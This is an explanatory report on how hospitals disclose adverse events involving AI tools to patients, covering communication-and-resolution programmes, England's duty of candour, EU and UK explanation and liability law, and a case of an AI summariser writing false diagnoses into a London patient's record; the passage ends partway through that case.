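# Explaining AI-involved adverse events to affected patients and the public

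## What patients are told after harm, and what changes when AI is involved

Medical care sometimes injures patients, and hospitals have established practices for what to tell them afterwards. Much of that care now involves artificial intelligence (AI). Programs predict which patients are about to deteriorate, mark suspicious areas on scans, and draft notes and letters. When one of these programs contributes to an injury, staff still need to tell the patient or family what happened, why, and what will change, but they may be unable to find out why the program gave the output it did.

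An adverse event is an unintended injury caused by care, or by a product or service, rather than by the person's illness. Researchers who run trials often use the term more broadly. The glossary of *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* defines it as any unfavourable outcome during or after treatment, whatever the cause. An error is the bad execution of a sound plan or the choice of a wrong one (Miziara and Miziara, 2025, *Recognition of medical error*). Many errors harm nobody, and an adverse event can happen without one, as when a patient reacts badly to a drug that any competent doctor would have prescribed. An AI error is an inaccurate output, and it leads to an adverse event only if someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it, and the patient is harmed as a result.

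Disclosure means telling the affected person that something went wrong, what staff know about it and what they will do. An apology expresses regret and may or may not accept responsibility. *The power and pain of words* (Benjamin, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between regret and responsibility with the example of a neighbour who can be sorry that a dog died or can apologise for having run it over.

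"Disclosure" is also the usual word for telling patients beforehand that AI is in use, which is separate from telling them about harm afterward. The EU's AI Act has required this advance notice since August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and Italian law requires it whenever AI plays a part in someone's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. A patient can receive this notice and never learn that the software later failed. But patients who never heard that AI was involved are unlikely to ask about it after an injury.

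### From silence to disclosure

PSNet's *Disclosure of Errors* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, describes hospitals' traditional response to injury as "deny-and-defend". Hospitals gave the family little information and admitted no fault, partly from fear of lawsuits and partly from embarrassment. This began to change in the United States around 2001, when the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, started requiring them to tell patients about unanticipated outcomes. The same year, the University of Michigan's health system started admitting fault and offering money whenever its own investigation found an error.

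Policy has since moved steadily in that direction. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) report in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* that the agency that runs Medicare now makes hospitals attest whether they have an evidence-based programme for responding to harm. Britain and the Australian state of Victoria have passed laws imposing a duty of candour, which is a duty to be open with a person harmed in care. Practice has changed less, and Benjamin and Gallagher judge that few organisations have made their process highly reliable. Miziara and Miziara cite research in which doctors disclosed only about 30% of harmful errors.

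The usual starting point for what patients want to hear after harm is *Patients' and physicians' attitudes regarding the disclosure of medical errors* (Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues, 2003), a study based on 13 focus groups with 52 patients and 46 physicians. The patients wanted to be told about every harmful error, including what happened, why it happened, what staff would do about the consequences and how they would prevent a recurrence. They also wanted an apology. The physicians agreed in principle that harmful errors should be disclosed, but said they chose their words carefully. They would describe the adverse event but often leave out that it was an error, why it happened or how recurrences would be prevented. In the University of Washington's *Doctors should consider providing more information to patients about medical errors* (2003), Gallagher said that patients took a missing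 apology to mean the doctor had not grasped how upsetting the error was. Doctors said they wanted to apologise but feared the legal consequences.

Focus groups of this size can show what people care about, but not how many care. Kathleen Mazor and colleagues surveyed 1,500 members of a US health plan, and *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* (Shannon, Espin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Nearly everyone wanted prompt disclosure (98.8%), an account of what would prevent similar errors (98.7%) and a full explanation (97.1%), while 87.6% wanted an apology. Most health-plan members answering such questions are imagining an injury rather than living with one, and they can easily say yes to every item. Still, prevention and explanation, the two items that depend on knowing the cause, ranked above apology.

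Shannon and colleagues' study shows how clinicians disclose an error when its cause is easy to explain. They filmed 49 physician-nurse teams in the US and Canada breaking bad news to an actress. In one scenario, a doctor had written "7U" on an order instead of the required "7 units", a nurse had read it as 70, and the patient had passed out from an insulin overdose. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and all but two included an apology. All 38 US teams discussed how to prevent a repeat, although the actresses had instructions to ask if nobody raised it. A clinician can explain this error and its remedy, writing out "units", to a layperson in a sentence or two.

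### How a communication-and-resolution programme works

The modern form of organised disclosure is the communication-and-resolution programme. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a widely used version, called CANDOR. The *Implementation Guide for the CANDOR Process* sets out the timetable. The process starts when a patient is unexpectedly harmed, even if nobody yet knows the cause. A trained staff member talks to the patient or family within 60 minutes. Meanwhile, others begin an investigation, which should finish within 30 to 45 days, and colleagues support the clinicians involved. Full disclosure normally waits for the findings. Under the *CANDOR Event Checklist*, staff then meet the family again, explain what they found and what they are changing, and offer to discuss financial restitution where appropriate.

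In the Massachusetts version, hospitals offered compensation only when a breach of the standard of care had caused serious harm. Patients whose care had met the standard got an explanation, sympathy and sometimes a waived bill.

Managers mainly worried that candour would lead to lawsuits. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared Michigan's claims before and after its disclosure programme began. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and average liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospital's revenue.

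These are before-and-after figures with no control group, so they cannot show that the programme caused the fall. Michigan had reformed its malpractice law in 1994, and claims were declining across the state in the later years of the study. The health system also employed nearly all its doctors and owned its insurer, which made it far easier to settle in the institution's name. The share of claims that ended in payment fell from 50.5% to 42.8%, but the researchers could not tell whether an honest account had satisfied people who would otherwise have wanted money or some people with good claims went unpaid.

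Better evidence comes from Massachusetts. Michelle Mello of Stanford and colleagues followed 989 events at six hospitals between 2013 and 2015, and only 5% led to claims or lawsuits, as Duff-Brown (2017) reported in *In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology does not lead to…* Of these events, 9% met the criteria for compensation, with a median payment of $75,000. (The article compares this with a national median of about $225,000 for plaintiffs who won malpractice suits, but people who sue and win probably have worse injuries on average, which would make the programme look less expensive than it is.) *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) added a comparison with similar hospitals that had no programme, which the earlier work lacked. Some of the four hospitals in the study saw better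 trends in new claims and legal defence costs, and none saw worse ones. These results suggest that being open and offering compensation does not cost hospitals more, but it is much less certain that it saves them money.

Moore and colleagues interviewed 30 patients and relatives at three US hospitals that ran the programmes. HealthDay's *Injured patients want more info on safety improvement efforts* (2017) reports that a small majority had a positive experience overall, but that hospitals rarely told them anything about preventing recurrences. This weakness bears directly on AI. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* reports that programmes there were good at explaining events that involved no substandard care, but less consistent about offering compensation when care had been substandard.

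There is less evidence on whether disclosure helps patients themselves. Sokol-Hessner (2025), in *Associations between organizational communication & patients' experience of prolonged emotional impact*, acknowledges that strong evidence has been lacking and cites surveys, including an Australian one in which 33% of patients who had received open disclosure felt angry, compared with 56% of those who had not. Hospitals that disclose may well treat patients better in other ways too, so the difference only suggests that disclosure helps.

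### What current guidance leaves out

In a 2026 guideline, CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals, instructs clinicians to talk to the patient as soon as possible, begin with empathy, share known facts in plain language and avoid hedges such as "if there was an error". They should admit what they do not know rather than speculate, and promise to come back when they know more.

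The guideline does not mention AI, and neither do AHRQ's implementation guide and checklist or PSNet's primer, which its editors last reviewed in 2024. Most of the advice still applies, since an injured person needs empathy and plain language whatever went wrong, but it leaves practical gaps. Under AHRQ's checklist, staff secure the room, leave equipment settings unchanged, and collect logs, monitor strips, pager records and video. The checklist does not include an AI model's version, input data or output. Securing the room does not preserve a model that runs on a vendor's servers, and the vendor may have updated it before anyone asks about it.

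### Three kinds of AI, two sources of opacity

Most of the AI in reported health care cases is a risk score, an image reader or a language model. A risk score uses facts from the patient's record, such as age, pulse and laboratory results, to estimate the chance of some outcome, and staff get an alert if the estimate is above a threshold. An image reader, trained on many labelled examples, marks or classifies what looks abnormal in a scan or photograph. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on the text so far. Chatbots use language models, as do AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note.

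AI tools fail in different ways. A predictive score can be badly calibrated for a group of patients who were barely represented in its training data. An image reader can miss a tumour because the picture is blurred. A language model can invent a drug dose in fluent, confident prose.

Opacity, the inability of users or investigators to tell why a system gave an output, can come from complexity or from secrecy. A large neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers, none of which stands for a reason that a doctor would recognise, so even its makers may be unable to explain a particular result. A much simpler system can be opaque because its vendor keeps it secret. For example, a vendor may refuse to reveal a risk score that is only a weighted sum of a dozen measurements, which anyone with the weights could check by hand. A contract, a regulator or a court can overcome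 secrecy, but none of them can make a complex network simple. Hospitals that tell a family "the computer can't explain itself" may be confusing the two problems, and the family would be right to ask whether the system is too complex to explain or the vendor is withholding the explanation.

Clinicians using the software can also be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or stop looking for problems because no alert has sounded. This complicates any explanation of what caused the harm, because the clinician could have caught the error, but the hospital bought the tool for clinicians to rely on, and it may have been right the previous two hundred times.

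### Two levels of explanation

Suppose a woman in hospital develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the hospital's risk-scoring system never scores her high enough to trigger an alert. The numbers here are invented. A case-level explanation gives the reasons for the system's output for this patient. In this example, her score stayed at 38, below the alert line of 50, mainly because steroids kept her temperature normal. A performance-level explanation describes how often, for whom and under what conditions the system errs. In this example, it missed 60 of 200 patients with sepsis over the past year, including 25 of the 40 on steroids.

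Someone can produce the performance-level account without looking inside the model, by comparing its past outputs with what happened to enough patients. From this account, the family learns that she belonged to a group for whom the tool works badly, and the hospital learns of a problem to fix. The account cannot establish that steroids were the reason in her case. The case-level account would establish that only if it matches what the model computed.

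Neither explains why no nurse or doctor examined her for six hours. Much of what a family wants to know is similar, such as what the screen showed, who saw it and what they did next. Staff can usually find this out, however opaque the model is.

### Which parts of a disclosure become harder

In the insulin overdose, a nurse found the patient unresponsive, and the faulty order was on paper. When AI is involved, the first obstacle is noticing that it played any part. An AI image reader that misses a tumour marks nothing, and months later the miss may look like bad luck or a radiologist's oversight. According to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, staff rarely tell patients when AI has contributed materially to a finding, so patients can seldom help identify its role. Communication-and-resolution programmes have an advantage here because harm triggers them, even if nobody has identified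 a cause. But an investigator who does not ask about software can complete the process without discovering that AI was involved.

Staff next have to name the cause. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, traces failures to incorrect training data, wrong generalisation from that data, or users misinterpreting the output. Telling these apart may require records that only the vendor holds, and 30 to 45 days is not long to get them. CRICO advises staff to admit when they don't know the cause and promise an answer later. This is sound for most injuries, where an answer usually exists, but with a complex model, "we don't know why" may be the final answer. Staff then have to say so without sounding evasive, to people who may already suspect a cover-up. Investigators may still learn something by other routes, such as running the system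 again on the same data.

Responsibility is harder to state when AI is involved because more parties share it: the clinician, the hospital that chose the tool and set its threshold, and the developer. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* notes that conventional negligence law does not easily divide blame among them. If a doctor reasonably relied on an approved tool that was wrong, reviewers may conclude that the care met the standard. A programme that pays only for breaches of that standard would then give the patient an explanation but no offer of compensation. Michigan's practice of settling in the institution's name suggests that the hospital could accept responsibility towards the patient first and argue with the vendor afterwards, though this is easier for a hospital that owns its insurer.

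Nearly everyone in Mazor's survey also wanted a promise that the error would not happen again. The Massachusetts investigations led to changes that a patient could picture, such as new labels on high-risk drugs and radio tags on surgical sponges. A hospital can seldom repair an AI model that it bought. It can lower the alert threshold, add a second human reader, stop using the tool for certain patients or switch it off, and it can report the failure to the vendor. Each of these has a drawback. A lower threshold, for example, catches more sepsis but also produces more false alarms, which staff learn to ignore. A vendor's update may fix one failure and introduce another, and a language model can give different answers to the same question on different days. Unless it switches the tool off, a hospital can honestly promise at most that such errors will be rarer or that someone is more likely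 to catch them, and it needs performance figures to support either promise.

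## Law and ethics: what explanation is owed

American hospitals have wide discretion over how much to tell an injured patient, whereas in England the law settles much of this. Since November 2014, Regulation 20 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014 has required health care organisations to be open about serious harm, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects them, can prosecute those that are not. Scotland and Wales have similar duties. Regulation 20 was not written for AI, but it covers several of the questions that AI raises.

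### England's duty of candour

The duty of candour applies when a "notifiable safety incident" occurs. For an NHS hospital, this is any unintended or unexpected event in someone's care that appears to have caused, or could still cause, their death or at least moderate harm. Quick (2022) explains in *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* that an unplanned return to surgery or extra time in hospital is enough to count as moderate harm.

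The duty to inform patients applies even when nobody made a mistake. It covers complications whose risk the patient accepted when consenting to treatment, so a hospital cannot avoid it by arguing that an AI tool performed as well as its maker promised. Even if a sepsis tool's specification allows it to miss one case in ten, the hospital must still tell each patient whose case it misses.

NHS hospitals also have to disclose incidents that "could" lead to harm. If a hospital finds that its image reader missed a suspicious shadow, it has to tell the patient even if the disease has not yet progressed. General practices, dentists and private clinics have to tell patients only once harm has occurred. Quick regrets this distinction because it permits a weaker form of candour outside NHS hospitals.

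The organisation must tell the patient or the family about the incident in person, as soon as reasonably practicable. It must give a truthful account of all the facts it knows at that point, explain what further enquiries it will make, and apologise. It must then put this in writing and pass on the results of the enquiries.

The duty covers facts known on a particular date, so staff do not have to wait until they are certain. If they had to establish the cause first, they would be tempted to guess, or they could stay silent for months while the patient might need further treatment or want independent advice. A hospital can therefore meet its first obligation after an AI failure by describing the tool's output, who saw it and what they did, and by admitting that it does not yet know why the tool produced that output.

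The obligation also applies again when new information emerges, however long ago the incident happened and whether or not the patient is suing. Quick calls this "long candour". It suits AI incidents well because a vendor may discover a fault a year later, while investigating a complaint from another hospital. A hospital that had told a family "we don't know why" would then have to go back to them.

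Patients do not always get the explanation Regulation 20 says they are owed, and enforcement has been light. The CQC fined Bradford's hospital trust £1,250 in 2019 for taking too long to apologise to a bereaved family, and Royal Cornwall Hospitals £16,250 for 13 breaches. The first case to reach court, against the Plymouth trust, ended in a £1,600 fine. A review of the first year of an NHS scheme for early reporting of severe birth injuries found that only 77% of trusts had notified the families, although all had notified the NHS's own claims body. *How does law and policy support providers of NHS healthcare in England* (Assame, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 laws, policies and studies and concluded that an organisation's culture can affect how it responds to harm more than either law or policy does.

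### What an apology admits

Regulation 20 requires an apology but defines it as an expression of sorrow or regret. That is less than a full apology, which Quick, following the legal scholar van Dijck, divides into remorse, an admission of fault and some form of reparation. Quick does not think every incident calls for a full apology. A patient who suffers a known complication despite good care is owed candour about it, but there is no fault to admit.

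Under section 2 of the Compensation Act 2006, an apology in England and Wales is not in itself an admission of liability. Quick finds no evidence that the provision has led to more or better apologies, and the government has never evaluated it.

Most American states have apology laws, which stop certain statements from being used in court as proof of fault. California's law covers expressions of sympathy but not an accompanying statement of fault, while Colorado's covers both when a health care provider is speaking to a patient or family. A Californian doctor can safely tell a patient "I'm sorry this happened to you", but if the doctor adds "we should never have relied on that software", a lawyer may be able to quote that addition in court. Apology laws therefore give the least protection to statements that assign responsibility among a doctor, a hospital and a supplier, which is the part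 of the conversation that AI makes most delicate.

In 2015 the British regulators of doctors and nurses issued joint guidance under which patients have a right to an apology from the most appropriate member of the team, "regardless of who or what may be responsible". "What" covers an algorithm as well as the faulty equipment and understaffed wards that the regulators presumably had in mind, so a doctor can apologise for harm that a tool helped to cause without first working out whether the tool, the doctor or the hospital was to blame.

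### Investigations that patients cannot see

Candour can conflict with the idea that staff will speak freely to safety investigators only if their words stay private. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of errors to patient safety organisations and makes those analyses confidential and privileged, so patients generally cannot obtain them even by suing. The privilege does not cover the medical record or other information that exists separately from the safety process. An AI tool's routine logs would normally count as separate information, so a hospital could tell a family what score the tool gave and when it sent an alert. The hospital's analysis of why the score was wrong, which is what the family most wants, may be privileged.

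England has a narrower version. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) examines a small number of serious risks across the NHS, and the law forbids it to disclose most of the material it gathers. Quick attacked this "safe space" while it was still a bill (it became law in 2022), arguing on principle that nobody has a stronger claim to the truth than the person harmed. Quick also saw a practical problem. Investigators would have to separate information relevant to the patient's care, which they could share, from "other" information, which they could not, and Quick expected the reasons behind the event, such as staffing, equipment and decision-making, to be withheld as "other".

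Supporters of the safe space point to aviation, where confidential reporting has a good record. Quick argues that most aviation reports concern near misses, which are much easier to admit than a death, and that nobody has shown that secrecy makes health care safer. This criticism is fair, but it shows only that the benefit is unproven. Quick also concedes that the prohibition binds HSSIB and not the hospital, which keeps its own duty of candour. AI gives supporters another argument, because a vendor might show a confidential investigator test results that it would never give to a hospital, and the family could then at least read conclusions based on them. This is a guess about how vendors would behave.

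### A sepsis patient and an unexplained score

These rules specify whom to tell and when, but are less clear on whether a hospital may use a tool it will be unable to explain afterwards. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* that hospitals usually should not use such tools in high-risk care.

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell, lethargic and mildly confused. Her vital signs are borderline. An AI triage system classifies her as low risk for sepsis, so staff postpone a senior review and see patients with higher scores first. Several hours later she goes into septic shock. A review finds that she had been taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Sepsis normally makes the heart race, so the drug had hidden one of the main signs the model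 relied on. The clinicians cannot find out why the system gave so little weight to her confusion, or how much each measurement contributed. The vendor refuses to reveal how the model works because it says this information is proprietary.

The argument depends on Ibrahim and Hudson's distinction between "epistemic limitation" and "structural opacity". Epistemic limitation is common in medicine. Doctors often cannot explain an outcome at first, but someone can usually review the decision, question the people involved and learn more. With structural opacity, the design of a system rules out a meaningful explanation however long anyone investigates. Nobody is at fault for ordinary uncertainty, but structural opacity results from choices by a developer and a buyer, who could have foreseen that a clinician would one day have no explanation to give a patient.

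They do not ask for a tour of the neural network. On their account, a meaningful explanation has three parts:

1. the main clinical features that drove the output, such as particular vital signs or test results;
2. the reasoning behind the output, in medical terms;
3. the known limits of the tool's reliability, or its error rates, for patients who present in that way.

The sepsis patient gets none of these with any confidence. Yet the tool could have passed the usual regulatory checks, which concentrate on accuracy and data quality. Ibrahim and Hudson conclude that the more dangerous a tool is, the more explanation should be required. A program that predicts missed appointments can be opaque, but a triage or acute diagnostic tool should have to support case-by-case auditing before any hospital deploys it, and its vendor should be legally required to supply the means of auditing it.

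The example illustrates the distinction imperfectly, because the main obstacle for the clinicians is the vendor's secrecy, which a contract or a court could overcome. The case shows that secrecy can prevent an explanation, but not that the explanation was impossible to obtain.

The three parts of the test also differ in difficulty. Error rates for patients on beta-blockers are a performance-level explanation, which a hospital or vendor can compile for even the most complex model. Identifying the features that drove one output is harder. The usual methods estimate how much each input contributed, but Ibrahim and Hudson warn that these estimates can be unstable or misrepresent the model. Explaining the model's reasoning "in medical terms" may be impossible in principle, because a network that learned statistical patterns from records need not contain anything like a clinical argument. A fluent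 medical rationale could then satisfy the second part of the test while misdescribing what the model did. The paper leaves open which technique would meet its standard for high-risk tools.

### Objections to requiring an explanation

Doctors cannot fully explain their judgments either. An experienced physician may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, and the reasons they give afterwards may be a reconstruction. Ibrahim and Hudson accept this but argue that human judgment can still be questioned, through testimony and reflection.

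This answer is partly right. People can be sincerely mistaken about their own reasoning, and a doctor who knows that the patient nearly died cannot easily recall what they were thinking six hours earlier. But questioning the doctor can also bring out what they had seen and been told, including whether anyone mentioned the beta-blocker, and investigators can compare those answers with the notes. Software is easier to test in one respect. If the vendor has kept the same version, an investigator can run it again on the woman's data with a faster heart rate and see whether the classification changes, which is impossible with a doctor. The comparison with human reasoning therefore weakens the case against complex models, but it gives more reason to object to vendors who don't allow such tests.

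A more serious objection is that accuracy may matter more than explanation. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. London pointed out that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also adopted useless or harmful treatments because the explanations for them seemed plausible. London concluded that doctors should judge an AI system by carefully testing how accurate and reliable it is for a specific purpose, and that insisting on interpretability could lead to deaths.

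Suppose that among 1,000 patients with sepsis an opaque tool misses 100 and an explainable one misses 130. Choosing the explainable tool means that 30 more people go untreated for longer, although each can be told why. Few patients would choose that in advance. Ibrahim and Hudson respond that medicine also depends on accountability, autonomy and trust, and that a tool can damage these while improving average outcomes. They are right that average outcomes are not all that matters ethically, but they don't indicate how many extra missed cases accountability would justify. They also advise hospitals to treat explainability in high-risk tools as a "non-negotiable ethical and legal requirement", although Regulation 20 does not require it and they concede that some opaque tools may be worth having.

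It is also unclear how often this choice arises. Ibrahim and Hudson cite a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin to support the claim that interpretable models sometimes perform worse, but her thesis is closer to the opposite, that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data are well structured. A triage score built from age, pulse and blood tests uses this sort of data. If Rudin is right, a hospital buying such a score may lose little or no accuracy by insisting on one that staff can interpret. London's argument is stronger for scans and photographs, where complex networks have a clearer advantage.

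London was also writing about which tools to adopt, while a family asks about an injury that has already happened. But the testing London calls for yields the error rates in Ibrahim and Hudson's third requirement. Both sides should therefore want a hospital to be able to tell the woman how often the tool misses sepsis in people on beta-blockers. A hospital that never asked for that figure has failed by either standard.

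A hospital's lawyer might argue that candour requires disclosing only what is known, so if the hospital does not know why the tool erred, it has nothing to explain. This is largely correct as a reading of Regulation 20. Staff could tell the woman that the tool rated her low risk, that they delayed a senior review because of this, that her beta-blocker may have distorted the rating, and that the vendor will not reveal how the tool works. That account would be candid and probably lawful. Quick reads the duty more broadly, as an obligation to explain why harm happened, even if this takes further investigation. On that reading, "we don't know" is acceptable on the first day, but the hospital has to make a real effort to find out.

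Ibrahim and Hudson's argument survives this objection in a modified form, applying less to what the hospital tells the patient than to how it bought the system. A hospital that signs a contract giving it no logs, no access to old versions and no right to the vendor's help has accepted in advance that it will know very little, and it can hardly use that ignorance as an excuse afterwards.

### What European law adds

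European Union law gives patients some rights to an explanation that do not depend on a hospital's goodwill, though each has a narrow scope.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used for emergency patient triage, prioritising emergency calls, and deciding eligibility for public health services. Most software that reads scans is not listed there. It counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs independent assessment. Ibrahim and Hudson's patient could therefore invoke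 Article 86 if she lived in France. The article would not cover a woman whose tumour was missed by an image reader, and it probably would not cover a sepsis alarm for patients already on a ward.

The explanation that Article 86 requires is also modest. A hospital has to describe the system's role, which it could arguably do by stating that the tool rated the patient low risk and that staff relied on this rating. The article does not clearly require the hospital to explain how the model arrived at the rating.

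Under the AI Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" package that would postpone the rules that classify and govern Annex III systems to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so a patient who invokes it before they take effect can point to the original date, but may face the argument that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

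The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older and in one way stronger. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15 entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. The equivalent for the sepsis patient would be telling her that a heart rate 20 beats per minute faster would have put her in the high-risk group (the figure is invented).

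The Court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court rather than simply refuse to disclose it. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the individual's and decides how much to release. National law cannot settle the matter in the company's favour in advance.

The main obstacle for patients is the word "solely". A doctor or nurse almost always stands between the software and the treatment, so most medical uses fall outside the rule. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. By this reasoning, a triage score that nurses follow nearly every time might qualify, although no ruling has yet extended this to a hospital. Evidence of automation bias would help the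 patient's case.

The new Product Liability Directive helps people suing a manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

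This differs from how the AI Act and the GDPR deal with opacity. It moves the cost of an unexplained failure from the injured person to the manufacturer but does not require anyone to explain the failure, so a patient could win damages and never learn why the tool went wrong. The threat of a presumption gives vendors a reason to keep records they can produce. However, tools on the market before the date stay under the old rules, so many injured patients will not benefit for some years.

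### The position in England

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so English patients also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. English courts may take account of the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on what that right means, but they need not follow it. But England has no equivalent of Article 86 or of the new directive's presumptions of defect, so an injured patient seeking compensation has to rely on older law.

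In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a statement on liability for AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) summarises it for health care. An NHS trust that uses AI to diagnose patients keeps a duty of care that it cannot delegate, and is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. But the patient still has to show that someone was careless. If the clinician reasonably relied on an output that was wrong, the trust will argue that there was no negligence, and the patient may have to pursue the developer instead.

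That route is uncertain too, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective "products" and software on its own may not be one. Clyde & Co's view is that a scanner with built-in AI probably qualifies, but a chatbot that a doctor consults may not. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition.

A company's secrecy matters most before anyone sues, because an English court can order the company to disclose documents and limit who sees them, while a hospital preparing to meet a family can rely only on its contract to get information. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises hospitals to record which AI tools and versions they were using at any time, keep audit trails of how staff considered the outputs, and make sure that clinicians can interpret a tool's recommendations. The advice is meant to help hospitals defend claims, but the same records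 would let them explain an event to a patient.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in 2025. The Commission's report, published on 10 September 2026, made 44 recommendations, several of which are relevant to what patients learn after they are harmed.

The Commission recommends that the health department bring together health care organisations from across the UK to ensure that patients have access to redress when care "falls below what is reasonably expected", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. This is a recommendation to hold discussions, and it ties redress to substandard care, so it would not help a patient whose doctor had reasonably trusted the tool.

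The recommendations on transparency are more concrete. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a proposal to let anyone search for safety information about a particular AI medical device, including adverse incidents. If it works, a family could find out whether the same tool had failed elsewhere, which they cannot reliably learn from a hospital meeting now. The database would presumably leave out AI scribes that only transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review, because, as HTN notes, these are not regulated as medical devices. The Commission also proposes a "proportionate" approach to telling patients in advance that AI is in use.

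The Commission's model of shared responsibility gives separate duties to manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators. Contracts between a manufacturer and a provider should set out the risk controls each has promised, so frontline staff do not carry all the responsibility once a tool is in use. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing blame for risks they cannot control. But its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations on product liability law, as Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports. Her criticism is strong, because clearer contractual duties do not give the patient anyone new to claim against.

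The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its early steps mostly concern the devices. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) lists trials of ways to monitor AI after deployment, draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to their products, and a consultation next year on how to classify those products. Better control of changes would at least help investigators find out which version was used in a patient's care.

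### Who speaks to the patient

After an AI-related injury, the clinician knows what happened at the bedside, the hospital knows why it bought the tool and how it configured the tool, and the vendor knows how the tool was built and where else it has failed. Regulation 20 puts the duty to speak on the organisation providing care, and doctors and nurses have their own professional duty to be open. A vendor that only supplies software has neither duty, and the patient has probably never heard of the vendor.

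The hospital has to give the account and collect the vendor's part of it. Referring the family to the vendor instead would be a poor interpretation of candour. NHS Resolution expects compensation claims to go far more often against the NHS organisation than against the developer. A hospital that pays a claim can try to recover the cost from the vendor later if its contract allows.

The clinician who relied on the tool will often be the right person to describe what happened and apologise, but should not have to answer for the procurement or the model. Someone with authority over those decisions also needs to be present. Staff should say which parts of the explanation come from the vendor, since they usually cannot check them and the vendor has an interest in how they sound. If the vendor has refused to answer, the hospital should tell the family so and explain what it is doing to get an answer.

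## Health care cases and incident reports

In the health care cases that have become public, the hospital or practice was seldom the first to tell the patient that AI was involved. One patient found a label in his medical record, others spotted mistakes in their medical notes, and one found out when Medicare refused his treatment for the third time. These cases show some of the ways disclosure fails. They cannot show how often it fails, because journalists, a patient watchdog and lawyers brought them to light, and people who have had a good explanation rarely need to contact any of these.

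### False diagnoses in a London patient's record

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy Londoner in his mid-twenties who received a letter in 2025 inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes, although he had never had the disease. He worried briefly, then assumed the letter was an administrative mistake. The next day he happened to have a routine blood test, where the nurse questioned the diagnosis. Together they found AI-generated summaries in his notes.

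The patient then asked for his full records. The entry that first recorded diabetes was marked "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a program from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents for general practices. The entry dated from about the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention the tonsillitis. Instead it recorded chest pain and breathlessness, probably from coronary artery disease, along with type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with their doses. It listed the source as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road, "Health City".

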